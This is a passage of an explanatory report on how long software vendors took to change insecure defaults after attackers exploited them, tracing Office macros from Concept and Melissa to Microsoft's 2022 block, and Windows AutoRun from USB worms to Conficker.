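# How long software vendors take to change insecure defaults after exploitation

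## What counts as an insecure default, and how the delay is timed

A default is the setting a product has if nobody changes it. An insecure default leaves a risky feature switched on, which exposes every customer who has never looked at the setting. The vendor can end most of that exposure with a secure-by-default change, which switches off or restricts the feature for everyone who has not chosen otherwise. Vendors have often delayed this change for years after attackers began to use the feature.

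Four cases from desktop computing are well documented. Macros in Microsoft Office are small programs stored inside documents. AutoRun was a Windows function that could start a program when someone inserted a disc or a USB stick. Flash was Adobe's browser plug-in for animation and video, and SMBv1 is the oldest version of the protocol Windows computers use to share files. Companies that sell AI agents now face a similar decision about agentic features, which let an AI model take actions such as browsing, running code and sending messages. The delays in the older cases give some guide to how long that decision may take.

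The principle that software should start out safe is older than all of these products. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" in a list of eight design principles for security. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless someone has granted permission. In *SoK*, Ruohonen (2024) reviewed 148 papers on safe and secure defaults and found none from before the late 1990s. The number of papers rose from the mid-2010s, largely because makers of routers, cameras and other connected devices were shipping them with weak passwords and open ports.

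### Why most users keep what they are given

How much a default matters depends on how many people change it. The best recent evidence comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They offered one randomly chosen group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, helped them change the setting, and then left them alone. In this group, 81% accepted. They could change the setting back after the two days, but among those who had switched, Bing's share was still 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

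In the exit survey, 38% of those who stayed with Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy. From a model fitted to the data, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the effort of switching hardly matters but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. If the same holds for security settings, making a setting easier to find would help less than one might hope. Inattention is probably worse for a setting that controls whether a document may run a program, because people don't see it many times a day as they do a search engine.

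Nisenoff, Sharma and Feamster (2022), in *User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings in Web Browsers*, studied a setting closer to security. DNS is the lookup that turns a website's name into a numerical address, and encrypting it stops eavesdroppers from seeing which sites a person visits. The researchers built working copies of popular browsers' settings pages, removed the browsers' names, and asked participants in an online survey to choose as they would on their own machine. In this test, 71.7% kept the default, and one of them reasoned that the developers must recommend it. The researchers also asked people to check the setting in their own browser. Of the 107 who could report it for Brave, Chrome, Edge or Opera, 85 (79.4%) had the default. After reading an explanation of what DNS does, 37% changed their choice in the mock-up.

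Nisenoff and colleagues caution against applying these percentages to the general population. Their participants knew that their choices would not affect their real browsers, and being asked the same question twice may have led some to change their answers.

Older figures for word processors disagree sharply. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool (2011) recalled an experiment from the early days of personal computers in which several hundred people sent in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. The program could save work automatically, but this was off by default, and the users whom Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason. In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeroes as a placeholder, and nobody ever gave him the real values. This is a blog anecdote without published data, but it shows how users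 can take a default as advice even when nobody has thought about it.

Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) found nearly the opposite in *User Customization of a Word Processor*. They collected the settings of 101 registered WordPerfect users after 28 days, and 92% had customised something. Only 4% had changed the menus, but 37% had changed how often the program made backups, mostly to make them more frequent. The people who used the program most also changed the most. So people do change settings when they notice them or when the settings get in the way of their work, but neither applies to a risky feature in the background.

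Ruohonen warns that much of what researchers write about the psychology of defaults is speculation, and cites one study in which owners of wireless networks frequently changed the settings. The share of users who keep an insecure default must vary by product, and nobody has measured it for most products. Still, when few people notice a setting, the vendor's choice very likely determines what happens to most users.

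### Vulnerabilities and features

An insecure default is often a feature that works as designed but that attackers can abuse, rather than a coding mistake that the vendor corrects with a patch. In *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012) separate software flaws, which are unintended errors in design or coding, from "software feature misuse". In feature misuse, the code does what its designers intended, but they trusted something that an attacker can abuse. Their example is an email program that displays formatted messages. Its designers assumed that nobody would send links disguised as harmless ones, but attackers did.

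A patch for a flaw takes nothing away from honest users, because a flaw is "purely negative" in the words of LeMay and colleagues, but switching off a feature breaks something for the customers who want it. LeMay and colleagues also set apart the settings that affect only security, such as the switch for a filter against fraudulent emails. Turning that filter on by default is a much easier decision for a vendor than turning off a feature that a customer's accounts department depends on.

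Vendors have defended themselves by distinguishing insecure defaults from vulnerabilities. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update*, argued on Microsoft's behalf that AutoRun was not a vulnerability because it worked by design. The distinction is still disputed. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue in which each known vulnerability gets a number. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the organisations that assign the numbers should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. The CVE Program expects more disputes over these decisions than over others, and it gives the first say to the organisation whose remit fits best, which is often the vendor.

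The exemption is wide, since it could cover a well-known, extensively documented feature however often attackers abuse it. People still label some defaults as vulnerabilities, though. GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, a database page for one such category of weakness, links to 504 catalogued vulnerabilities.

The well-known figures on patching speed do not measure how fast vendors change defaults. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to repair what it reports. Schoen (2022) counted 376 such reports between 2019 and 2021, of which vendors had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. According to Techzine's *Software vendors fix security bugs in 52 days on average* (2022), the average repair took 67 days in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. These averages measure the time from a private report, which may come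 before any attack, to the release of a patch, and the vendor is under a deadline throughout. A feature that works as documented has no code to repair and usually no deadline, and the vendor has to consider the customers that changing the default will annoy.

A case can involve both a code flaw and an insecure default. Attackers got in through Flash and SMBv1 largely by exploiting code flaws, which Adobe and Microsoft patched one after another while the components stayed on. For a default, the delay that matters is the time until the vendor stopped exposing everyone to the component, however quickly individual flaws were patched.

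### Where the clock starts and stops

A delay needs a start and an end, and both are open to argument. Two start points are in use here.

First exploitation (start point A) is the earliest documented malicious use against real victims. Researchers' demonstrations and warnings that an attack would be possible do not count. Exploitation may have begun earlier without anyone noticing or recording it.

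Mass exploitation (start point B) is the first outbreak that reached very many victims and wide public notice. No exact threshold separates a large outbreak from a mass one, so choosing the date takes some judgement. It is the fairer date for measuring how a vendor responds to pressure, because the vendor may never have noticed a few quiet attacks. First exploitation is the better date for measuring how long customers were at risk.

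The delay has three end points. The commitment (end point 1) is the date of the vendor's first public statement that the default will change. It protects nobody by itself, and the change may ship later than planned. The new default (end point 2) is the date the safer setting ships in the current version, so new installations get it. The installed-base change (end point 3) is the date the safer setting reaches most existing users automatically.

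The last two dates can be far apart. Customers who bought software on a disc might keep the old version, and its old default, for a decade. A modern browser updates itself, so the two dates nearly coincide. But automatic updates can still miss people. Nisenoff and colleagues surveyed Android phone owners and found that 34 of the 83 who located the encrypted DNS setting had it off. The current default was automatic encryption, and none of the 34 remembered changing it. The researchers suspect that the newer default never reached those phones.

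Vendors sometimes release a safer default and then withdraw it after complaints. After such a rollback, the delay ends on the date the safer setting returned for good. Some defaults have not changed at all, so only a minimum delay is known for them. These censored cases still help in estimating the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a default changes given that it has not changed yet.

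### Steps that change no default

Vendors usually take several steps before they change a default, and announcements can make these look like the change itself. The most misleading is deprecation, a notice that a feature may be removed later. Microsoft's *Features removed or no longer developed in Windows Server* defines a deprecated component as one that Microsoft no longer develops but still ships, supports and supplies with security updates. Microsoft's 2013 list, *Features Removed or Deprecated in Windows Server 2012 R2*, includes SMBv1 among the deprecated features, under the name SMB 1.0. It advises administrators to plan for alternatives and says that everything deprecated was still available in that release. The notice left a server exactly as exposed as before unless its administrator read it and acted on it.

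Vendors can remove an insecure feature long after they disable it by default. Microsoft disabled the old DES encryption method in Windows Server 2008 R2 but didn't remove it until Windows Server 2025. The delay measured here ends when the default changes.

An opt-in protection is a safer setting that the user or administrator must turn on. Vendors often offer one early because it upsets nobody. In a large organisation it can be effective, since one administrator may set the policy for thousands of machines. Most home users have no administrator, and the evidence on kept defaults suggests that few of them will look for the setting. In one study in Ruohonen's review, participants were happy to use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) when it was part of registration, but would not go through the steps to add it afterwards.

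### The same history, timed six ways

An invented case shows how much the measured delay depends on the choice of dates. Suppose a company called Norwell sells an email program that runs small scripts inside messages by default. In March 2010 criminals use the scripts to rob a few firms, and a security company publishes a report on the attacks. In June 2013 Norwell adds an option that lets administrators block scripts, and in 2014 it deprecates them. In September 2015 a worm spreads through the scripts to millions of computers and is covered on the evening news. Norwell promises in January 2016 to block scripts by default, releases a new version that does so in September 2016, and pushes the safer setting to people still running older versions in October 2018.

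| | Commitment (January 2016) | New default (September 2016) | Installed-base change (October 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first exploitation (March 2010) | 5 years 10 months | 6 years 6 months | 8 years 7 months |
| From mass exploitation (September 2015) | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years 1 month |

Norwell's press office could truthfully say the company responded within four months, even though a customer still on the old version in 2018 had waited more than eight years. The table omits the 2013 option and the 2014 deprecation because scripts still ran after each for users who had done nothing.

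Each of the four case histories ends with a table of these five dates, so readers can work out any of the six delays. If a vendor never took one of the steps, the table leaves that date blank.

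## 1995 to 2023: Office macros

Macro viruses appeared in 1995, but Microsoft did not begin to block macros from the internet by default until 2022, the longest delay of the four cases. In the meantime it tried warnings, security levels and a setting for administrators, and it shipped a safer default for Word that it later dropped.

### How a document could run a program

A macro is a stored series of commands that an Office program can run so that the user doesn't have to repeat them by hand. Early versions of Word had their own macro language, WordBasic. From 1997 the Office programs shared a more powerful language, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), whose macros can do most of what an ordinary program can. According to *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (Lagadec, 2019), they can download files, run system commands and simulate keystrokes, all with functions that Office has had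 since 1997.

Macros became dangerous because Word kept them in the same file as the text and ran some of them without asking the user. A macro named AutoOpen ran as soon as someone opened the document, and one named after a menu command, such as FileSaveAs, ran whenever the user chose that command. Businesses liked this because they could adapt Word to their own procedures, for example to stop staff from printing confidential documents by mistake. But macros also let people write viruses without low-level programming skills, as Ducklin explains in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022). People exchanged documents far more often than programs, so a virus in a document had many more chances to spread.

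### Concept, August 1995

The first macro virus to spread widely was Concept. *Concept*, a July 1996 essay by Wells, describes how it worked. When someone opened an infected document, its AutoOpen macro checked whether that copy of Word already had the virus. If not, the macro copied the virus into Normal.dot, the template that Word loads every time it starts, and displayed a box containing the numeral 1. From then on, the virus's version of FileSaveAs replaced the normal command and added the virus to each document the user saved with it. Another macro, PayLoad, contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point."

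On 9 August 1995, Sarah Gordon, a researcher at an antivirus company, posted the earliest description of the virus that Wells had seen. Microsoft helped to spread the virus by sending infected CD-ROMs to hardware manufacturers so that they could test Windows 95, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, published that September. A Microsoft product manager called the virus "a wake-up call", but the company said that fewer than 0.5% of the Word users calling its support lines reported problems with it.

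Wells judged that within a year Concept had become the most common virus in the world. It had topped the monthly table in the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* since March 1996. In July 1996 the magazine tested 24 antivirus scanners in default mode, and eight still missed it. Nobody counted the infected computers, and Wells had only anecdotes about large companies, such as one about a virus expert who had found Concept in every Fortune 100 company he visited in New York.

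August 1995 is the date of first exploitation here because Concept altered strangers' copies of Word without their consent, on a very large scale. One could argue that it was only a demonstration, since it did no deliberate damage and Microsoft called it a "prank macro", as Ducklin recalls in *That didn't last!* (2022). But starting with the first destructive macro virus would shorten the delay of almost 27 years only slightly, because virus writers soon copied the method. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 macro viruses for Word and other products.

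### Melissa, March 1999

That count of macro viruses comes from an FAQ about Melissa, the macro virus that made the problem famous. CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security incidents, published it two months after the outbreak. The first confirmed reports came on Friday 26 March 1999, and by Monday 29 March Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. More than 300 organisations reported infections directly to CERT/CC. One site received 32,000 emails carrying the virus within 45 minutes, and some sites had to take their mail systems offline.

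Melissa spread much faster than Concept because it didn't depend on people sharing files. Once its macro ran, it used Outlook, Microsoft's email program, to send the infected document to other people. In its advisory, CERT/CC found no sign that Melissa exploited any new vulnerability. The recipient had to open the document and let the macro run, and Word then worked as designed.

Mass exploitation in this case dates from Melissa, which led Microsoft to email its customers and post instructions on its website within days. Concept might also qualify, since it was in offices all over the world by mid-1996, but Microsoft could treat it as a nuisance. Counting from Concept would add almost three years to the delay.

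### The Office 97 warning

Office already warned people about macros by the time of Melissa. The warning first appeared in Word 7.0a, an update to the version before Word 97, and Word 97 displayed it too, according to Virus Bulletin (1999). Microsoft's support article *WD97* quotes the warning, which includes the sentence "Some macros may contain viruses that could harm your computer." Users could disable the macros, enable them or not open the document. The warning was on by default, and "Disable Macros" was the preselected button.

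Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compared the warnings in each version of Office and found this one pretty clear about the danger. Melissa spread anyway, probably in part because the infected file came from the computer of someone the recipient knew, which gave the recipient a specific reason to open it despite a general warning about viruses.

A variant called Papa, which spread through Excel workbooks, appeared on 29 March. In a statement the next day, Microsoft (1999) reported that the email carrying it could include the line "Urgent info inside. Disregard macro warning." Microsoft also assured customers that Office protected them if they left the warning on and disabled any macro they weren't sure of. This was true, but it left customers to judge each document, and a sender could influence that judgement with a line like the one in Papa's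 email.

### The Office 2000 security levels

Office 2000 introduced security levels for macros. At High, an Office program ran only macros with a digital signature from a publisher the user trusted. At Medium, it asked the user each time whether to run macros, much as Word 97 had. At Low, it ran all macros.

The default varied across Office. In a security bulletin covering Word 97 to Word 2002, Microsoft said that Word 2000 and Word 2002 enabled only macros signed by a trusted party by default. O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* gives High as the default without naming exceptions, but Microsoft's support article *XL2000* gives Medium as the default for Excel.

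Microsoft made a secure-by-default change to Word about four years after Concept. It also tried to extend the change to Excel. An update that tightened Outlook against malicious email also raised Excel's macro security level to High, and the buttons on some customers' spreadsheets stopped working. In some cases a macro failed to run and Excel displayed no message. Microsoft's remedy in the support article was to change the level back to Medium or Low.

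Microsoft also dropped the stricter default for Word. Dormann found similar dialogs in Office 2000 through Office 2003, with no button to run a blocked macro. Office 2007 replaced them with a bar across the top of the document. The bar's "Options" button opened a window that explained the risk and let the user choose "Enable this content". Under the rule for rollbacks, the delay for Word therefore continues until the safer setting returned in 2022.

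Dormann presumes that Microsoft wanted to avoid "dialog fatigue", in which people see so many warnings that they click through them. Microsoft had also already made it harder for macros to copy themselves from a template into clean documents, which according to Ducklin helped kill off self-spreading macro viruses. With fewer outbreaks, a strict default may have seemed to offer too little benefit to justify its drawbacks, though Microsoft never gave this as its reason.

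### The "Enable Content" button

Office 2010 removed the intermediate window. The bar now had one obvious button, "Enable Content", which ran the macros straight away. Dormann called this "a step backwards", because the bar gave no information about the consequences. The words "Macros have been disabled" on the bar linked to an explanation, but Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, noticed this only while finishing the article. Clicking the button also made the file a Trusted Document, so Office ran its macros from then on without asking.

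Office 2010 also introduced Protected View, which opens files from the internet in an isolated, read-only mode with macros off. Users could leave it with one click, which ended that protection.

Macro malware came back around 2014. Lagadec lists Dridex, Trickbot and the Locky ransomware among the malware that has used macros since then. Criminals emailed a malicious document to each victim instead of using macros that copied themselves from document to document, and the macro usually downloaded or installed the main malware. The document often contained instructions to click the "Enable Content" button, sometimes with a plausible excuse and an arrow pointing at the button. Lagadec warned defenders that clicking it is "exactly as dangerous as launching an unknown executable file."

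An exploit for a coding flaw may work only on certain versions of Windows or Office, whereas a macro works wherever Office does, Dormann noted in an analysis published on 8 June 2016. The next day the US government repeated the warning about macros in CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016), a short alert that referred readers to Dormann's analysis.

### The 2016 policy for administrators

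Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (22 March 2016) announced a policy that let administrators block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Employees who opened such a file saw a notice that their administrator had blocked the macros, with no button to override it. The post also reported that 98% of the Office-targeted threats Microsoft's email protection service detected in companies used macros, though this figure does not show how many infections succeeded. Many customers asked for the same policy in Office 2013, and Microsoft added it that September (*Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection*, 2016).

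This was almost the same protection that everyone received in 2022, but, as Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* (2016) pointed out the next day, it helped only if someone turned it on. To do so, home users and small businesses without an administrator had to find the policy editor or edit the Windows registry by hand.

Six years later, attackers still commonly used macros to break into companies. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites figures from two security firms, Expel and Netskope. In Expel's report for the first quarter of 2022, 82% of pre-ransomware incidents began with either macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. Netskope reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked. Both figures cover only the firms' own customers, and Expel's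 includes attacks that did not use macros.

According to Ducklin, who worked for the security company Sophos, the security industry spent years asking Microsoft for a version of Office that people could install without VBA, or at least with VBA off, and Microsoft always refused. Microsoft argued that reviewers and customers judge a program by what it does when they first open it, and that a competitor could have presented Office as a suite with no macros. Ducklin admits to simplifying this argument enormously, and Sophos was one of the companies asking. Still, his account fits what happened in Excel 2000, where customers noticed the protection only when it broke their spreadsheets.

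### Excel 4.0 macros, 2021

Microsoft first changed the default for an older and less common kind of macro. Excel 4.0 macros, also called XLM or XL4 macros, date from 1992 and consist of commands typed into spreadsheet cells. In July 2021 Microsoft added an option to restrict them. It made the restricted setting the default in October 2021 for subscribers who received updates first, and scheduled the change for July 2022 for organisations that received updates last. ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default* reports that Microsoft told customers of the plan by email in October 2021.

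Microsoft took three months to turn the option into the default, compared with six years for VBA macros from the internet. Most companies had probably written their newer macros in VBA, so fewer would have noticed the loss. But the comparison makes Microsoft look faster than it was, because attackers could have abused this older kind of macro at any time in the previous three decades.

### How the 2022 block works

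In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. *Microsoft Office default change* (2022), on the notice-archiving site cloudscout.one, reproduces Microsoft's notice to administrators, dated 8 February. In a blog post quoted by SC Media, Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer acknowledged that despite the notification bar, "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button."

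The block depends on a tag called the Mark of the Web. Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, traces it to Internet Explorer, which added a comment to saved web pages so that they would run with the restrictions of the site they came from. Microsoft later extended the idea to other files. When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows attaches a hidden record with a number for the zone it came from, which is 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites and 3 for the internet. The tag exists only on disks with the NTFS file system, so a file copied to a USB stick formatted with the older FAT32 system loses it.

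When someone opens a tagged file that contains macros, Office goes through the following checks and stops at the first one that applies, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted, Office runs the macros.
2. If a publisher on the computer's trusted list has signed the macros, Office runs them.
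3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it and either runs or blocks them.
4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the change, Office runs the macros.
5. In every other case, Office blocks the macros.

Only the last step is new. Before the change, Office checked the user's macro settings at this point and, by default, displayed the bar with the "Enable Content" button. Now it displays a "Security Risk" banner with a "Learn More" button that opens an article about the danger.

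A user can still run the macro by closing the document, right-clicking the file, opening its properties and ticking a box marked "Unblock", which removes the Mark of the Web. A criminal can try to talk someone through these steps, as Ducklin warned at the time, but they take longer and can't be done from inside the document.

The block also has gaps. It covers Office on Windows but not on Macs, phones or the web. Files that arrive through the OneDrive sync program carry no tag, and files that users had already trusted still run their macros. At first the block covered only Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word. Microsoft added Publisher on 14 February 2023 and Project on 13 August 2024.

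### Rollout and rollback

Microsoft sends Office updates to subscribers through several channels, including a preview channel for people who test new versions, the Current Channel, which delivers new features as soon as they are ready, and the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, for organisations that want changes rarely. The block reached the preview channel on 12 April 2022. According to a June notice to administrators, which cloudscout.one (2022) also preserves, the rollout to the whole Current Channel would be complete "soon".

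Microsoft then withdrew the block without announcing it. APH Networks' *Microsoft rolls back blocking Office VBA macros by default*, an extract from a report in The Verge, dates the reversal to 30 June, a date that does not appear in Microsoft's notices. Microsoft first confirmed the reversal publicly on 6 July, when a user, Vince Hardwick, asked in the comments under its blog post whether the change had been removed. A Microsoft employee replied that a rollback had started and apologised for starting it before announcing it. The exchange appears in No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022). Administrators received a notice on 7 July that cited "feedback", and by 11 July Microsoft was describing the rollback as temporary.

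The complaints came from customers who used macros for work. Sophos pointed in particular to organisations that shared files through cloud services, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive. These organisations thought of the servers as internal, but Windows could treat files from a server as coming from the internet unless an administrator had listed that server as trusted. Mike Wolfe, the developer behind No Longer Set, thought the policy was sound but described Office users' reaction as "collective rage".

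Security specialists objected to the rollback. Shane Huntley of Google's Threat Analysis Group called it a "sad decision" in a tweet reproduced in TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns* (2022). He thought blocking macros would do far more against real threats than all the blog posts about attackers. In *Microsoft rolls back plan to block macros by default*, Graham Cluley pointed out that Microsoft had itself distributed Concept on CD-ROM more than 25 years earlier. AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please* (2022) called for the block to return. Some administrators objected mainly to the lack of notice, and one quoted in Anvilogic's *Undoing Microsoft Macros Block By Default* (2022) called the reversal "very poor product management."

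On 20 July Microsoft told administrators that the rollout would resume, and on 27 July the block began to reach the Current Channel again. Microsoft said in the notice that it had rewritten its instructions for users and administrators, with more on SharePoint and shared network folders, but it mentioned no change to the block itself. If better instructions were enough, Microsoft could have published them before April. The objections delayed the block by about four weeks, a short time compared with the decades before Microsoft announced it.

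The block reached the Monthly Enterprise Channel on 11 October 2022 and the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, the last of the main channels, on 10 January 2023. In February 2022 Microsoft had also promised it for Office 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2021, at "a future date to be determined". Microsoft's published table of rollout dates has no separate entry for any of these versions.

### Did attackers stop using macros?

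Attackers turned away from macros while the block was still pending. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security company Proofpoint, counted campaigns that the company's researchers had analysed by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number using macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66%, while the number using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%.

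A container file, such as an ISO disk image or a RAR archive, holds other files. Windows tags a container that arrives from the internet, but often doesn't tag the files extracted from it, so a document from an ISO file could open with the old "Enable Content" button. Attackers could also leave out macros and put a program in the container. Windows shortcuts (LNK files) can launch commands when clicked. Campaigns with LNK files rose by 1,675%, which must reflect a tiny starting number, since one campaign growing at that rate becomes about 18. Use of ISO files rose by more than 150%.

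Proofpoint attributes the shift to Microsoft's announcements, but the dates make this hard to establish. Its figures end in June 2022, and the block reached the Current Channel permanently on 27 July. Until then it had protected only people on the preview channel and, for a few weeks at most, some on the Current Channel. Most of the fall therefore came before most customers had the new default.

Microsoft's announcement of the block may have been enough to make macros less worthwhile, leading attackers to switch to other methods before it took effect. The timing is consistent with this. At least 10 of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using LNK files after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 groups using ISO files started after January.

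Some of the 66% is probably also due to the Excel 4.0 change, a default that was already in force. Microsoft had begun to disable Excel 4.0 macros in October 2021, the first month of the data, and Proofpoint counted them together with VBA macros.

A few large groups can also shift the totals. Use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, which Proofpoint attributes to the group behind the Emotet malware, and Emotet's activity dropped in April as the group tried other kinds of attachment. Use of VBA macros rose slightly across many groups in March and April, then fell again in May and June. A comparison between two individual months depends heavily on which groups were active in each.

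Attackers also had other reasons to use containers. Wixey notes that archives are harder for security products to inspect, especially when the attacker protects them with a password and puts the password in the email. Attackers had used ISO files since at least 2019, well before Microsoft's announcement.

Wixey's data from Sophos customers between April and September 2022 partly matches Proofpoint's. Detections of the common Office formats fell, and detections of disk images rose to a peak in July. But detections of common archives such as ZIP and RAR barely changed until a spike in early September, and Wixey found it "hard to say" whether archives were replacing macros. Microsoft declined to comment on the Proofpoint figures when The Record asked about them for *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022).

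The announcement probably hastened the decline of macros, though no data set separates its effect from that of other causes. Neither source measured whether fewer people became victims, and attackers who switch to disk images still infect computers. Makers of archive programs then faced a decision like Microsoft's. 7-Zip 22.00 added an option to pass the Mark of the Web on to extracted files, but its developer left it off by default.

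### The five dates

This report dates the new default from 27 July 2022, when Microsoft restored the block permanently, rather than from the April preview release. That is just under 27 years after first exploitation and 23 years and 4 months after Melissa. The date for the installed-base change is when the block reached the last main subscription channel. It is the weakest of the five dates, because people with older versions may have received the block later and nobody has published the number of users on each version.

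| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First exploitation (start point A) | August 1995 | Researchers describe Concept, already spreading in Word documents |
| Mass exploitation (start point B) | 26 March 1999 | Melissa outbreak begins |
| Commitment (end point 1) | February 2022 | Microsoft announces that Office will block internet macros by default |
| New default (end point 2) | 27 July 2022 | Block returns to the Current Channel after the rollback |
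| Installed-base change (end point 3) | 10 January 2023 | Block reaches the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel |

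## 2005 to 2011: Windows AutoRun

Microsoft turned off AutoRun for USB drives in Windows 7, released in October 2009. This was roughly four years after worms probably began to abuse the feature and nine months after the Conficker worm made the problem widely known. Microsoft took far longer to change the default for Office macros. Users of older Windows versions did not get the safer AutoRun default automatically until February 2011.

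### How a USB drive could start a program

AutoRun starts a program automatically, as Microsoft explained in an April 2009 blog post, whereas AutoPlay shows a menu where the user chooses what to do with a disc or drive, such as play its music. Both used autorun.inf, a small text file on the disc or drive in which a software company could name a program for Windows to start or add its own entry to the AutoPlay menu. Many companies used it to start their installers.

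An infected computer can copy a worm onto a USB stick but not onto a factory-made CD. Microsoft originally left AutoPlay off for removable drives. It turned AutoPlay on for them in Windows XP Service Pack 2 (2004), according to a Microsoft support article that a reader quoted under a post by Carothers on a SANS Institute website.

From then on a worm could travel by USB stick. When someone plugged a stick into an infected computer, the worm copied itself there and wrote an autorun.inf file that named the copy. When the owner plugged the stick into another computer, Windows read the file. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, lists three ways the program could then start. Windows might run it as soon as someone connected the drive, or when the user clicked the drive's icon expecting to see the files, or the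 user might choose it from the AutoPlay menu.

Conficker's version of the menu trick was hard to spot. In *Improvements to AutoPlay*, a post on Microsoft's Windows 7 blog, Cohen, a program manager at Microsoft, showed the menu for an infected USB stick of photos. It had two entries for opening the folder to view the files. The higher one ran the worm, and the other was the normal Windows command. Cohen admitted that even a knowledgeable person who took care not to run untrusted software could easily pick the wrong one. Office had at least warned people that a macro might contain a virus, but the worm's author wrote the label on the malicious AutoPlay entry.

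### The first worms on USB sticks

Nobody recorded the start of these attacks as carefully as Wells did for Concept. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, published in June 2011, dates the abuse back more than a decade but gives no early example. Any attack that old would predate the 2004 change that exposed USB sticks by default.

Two accounts together suggest that SillyFDC, a worm that copied itself between removable drives and computers, appeared in about 2005. Anderson (2023), in *Looking back*, a post on a security company's blog, describes a worm that entered US military networks in 2008 as a variant of a fairly harmless one that was three years old. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* identifies the older worm as SillyFDC. Neither account describes a victim from 2005.

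The evidence from 2006 includes warnings but no clear attack. In *Hacking Computers Over USB*, Schneier quoted an article that urged Microsoft to remove AutoRun, as Apple had removed a similar feature from the Macintosh after a virus used it in 1998. He also described a security tester who scattered USB sticks around a credit union and watched employees take them to their desks. Four days later, he added a correction saying that the test had not used AutoRun.

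*New Worm Targets Portable Memory Drives* (2007), published in May, is the earliest contemporary report of an actual worm. It describes SillyFD-AA, which searched for floppy disks and USB sticks, hid an autorun.inf file on them and changed the title of Internet Explorer windows to say that "1BYTE" had hacked the computer. Graham Cluley, then at Sophos, said that the worm had not spread widely and that the company was warning people because of the potential danger. Sophos advised users to disable AutoRun.

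The best estimate of first exploitation is therefore about 2005, and the latest reasonable date is May 2007. Using the later date would shorten the delay by roughly two years.

### agent.btz and Conficker

The military worm was agent.btz. William Lynn, the US deputy defence secretary, revealed in a 2010 essay that it had come from an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. SC Magazine's *Pentagon official reveals most significant military breach* reports his claim that a foreign spy agency had put the code on the drive. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*, the worm uploaded itself to a network run by US Central Command and spread through classified and unclassified systems.

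Some of the people who cleaned up after the worm doubted that an intelligence agency had launched it. One officer told the reporter who wrote the Brookings piece that investigators never established who was responsible, and the reporter wondered why an intelligence agency would launch such a feeble attack. The Pentagon took the worm seriously enough to ban thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010. But the government kept the details secret until 2010, so the breach could put little public pressure on Microsoft before then.

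The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread rapidly in January 2009, partly because a new variant could spread through USB drives, TahawulTech reported. Conficker also exploited a coding flaw in Windows and guessed weak passwords. Microsoft had patched the flaw in October 2008, but the patch did not stop the worm from spreading through USB drives. The original version of Conficker did not use AutoRun, so mass exploitation of AutoRun dates from January 2009.

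### An off switch that did not fully work

Users could, in theory, protect themselves from these worms by turning AutoRun off, but on 20 January 2009 US-CERT warned that Microsoft's instructions for doing so were "not fully effective". Windows had two relevant settings in its registry, the database that stores its configuration. Changing one did not stop newly connected devices from running code. Microsoft's documentation said that setting the other to its highest value disabled AutoPlay on all types of drives, but Windows could still run a program when the user clicked the drive's icon. US-CERT recommended a workaround by two outside researchers that made Windows ignore every autorun.inf file.

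Microsoft already had a fix for the second setting, but only Vista and Windows Server 2008 received it automatically. XP users had to find and install it themselves until 24 February 2009, when Microsoft began sending it to them automatically too. Microsoft (2009) stated in the accompanying advisory that the update did not change the values of the settings. The update therefore gave administrators who had followed the instructions the protection they thought they already had, but left everyone else as exposed as before.

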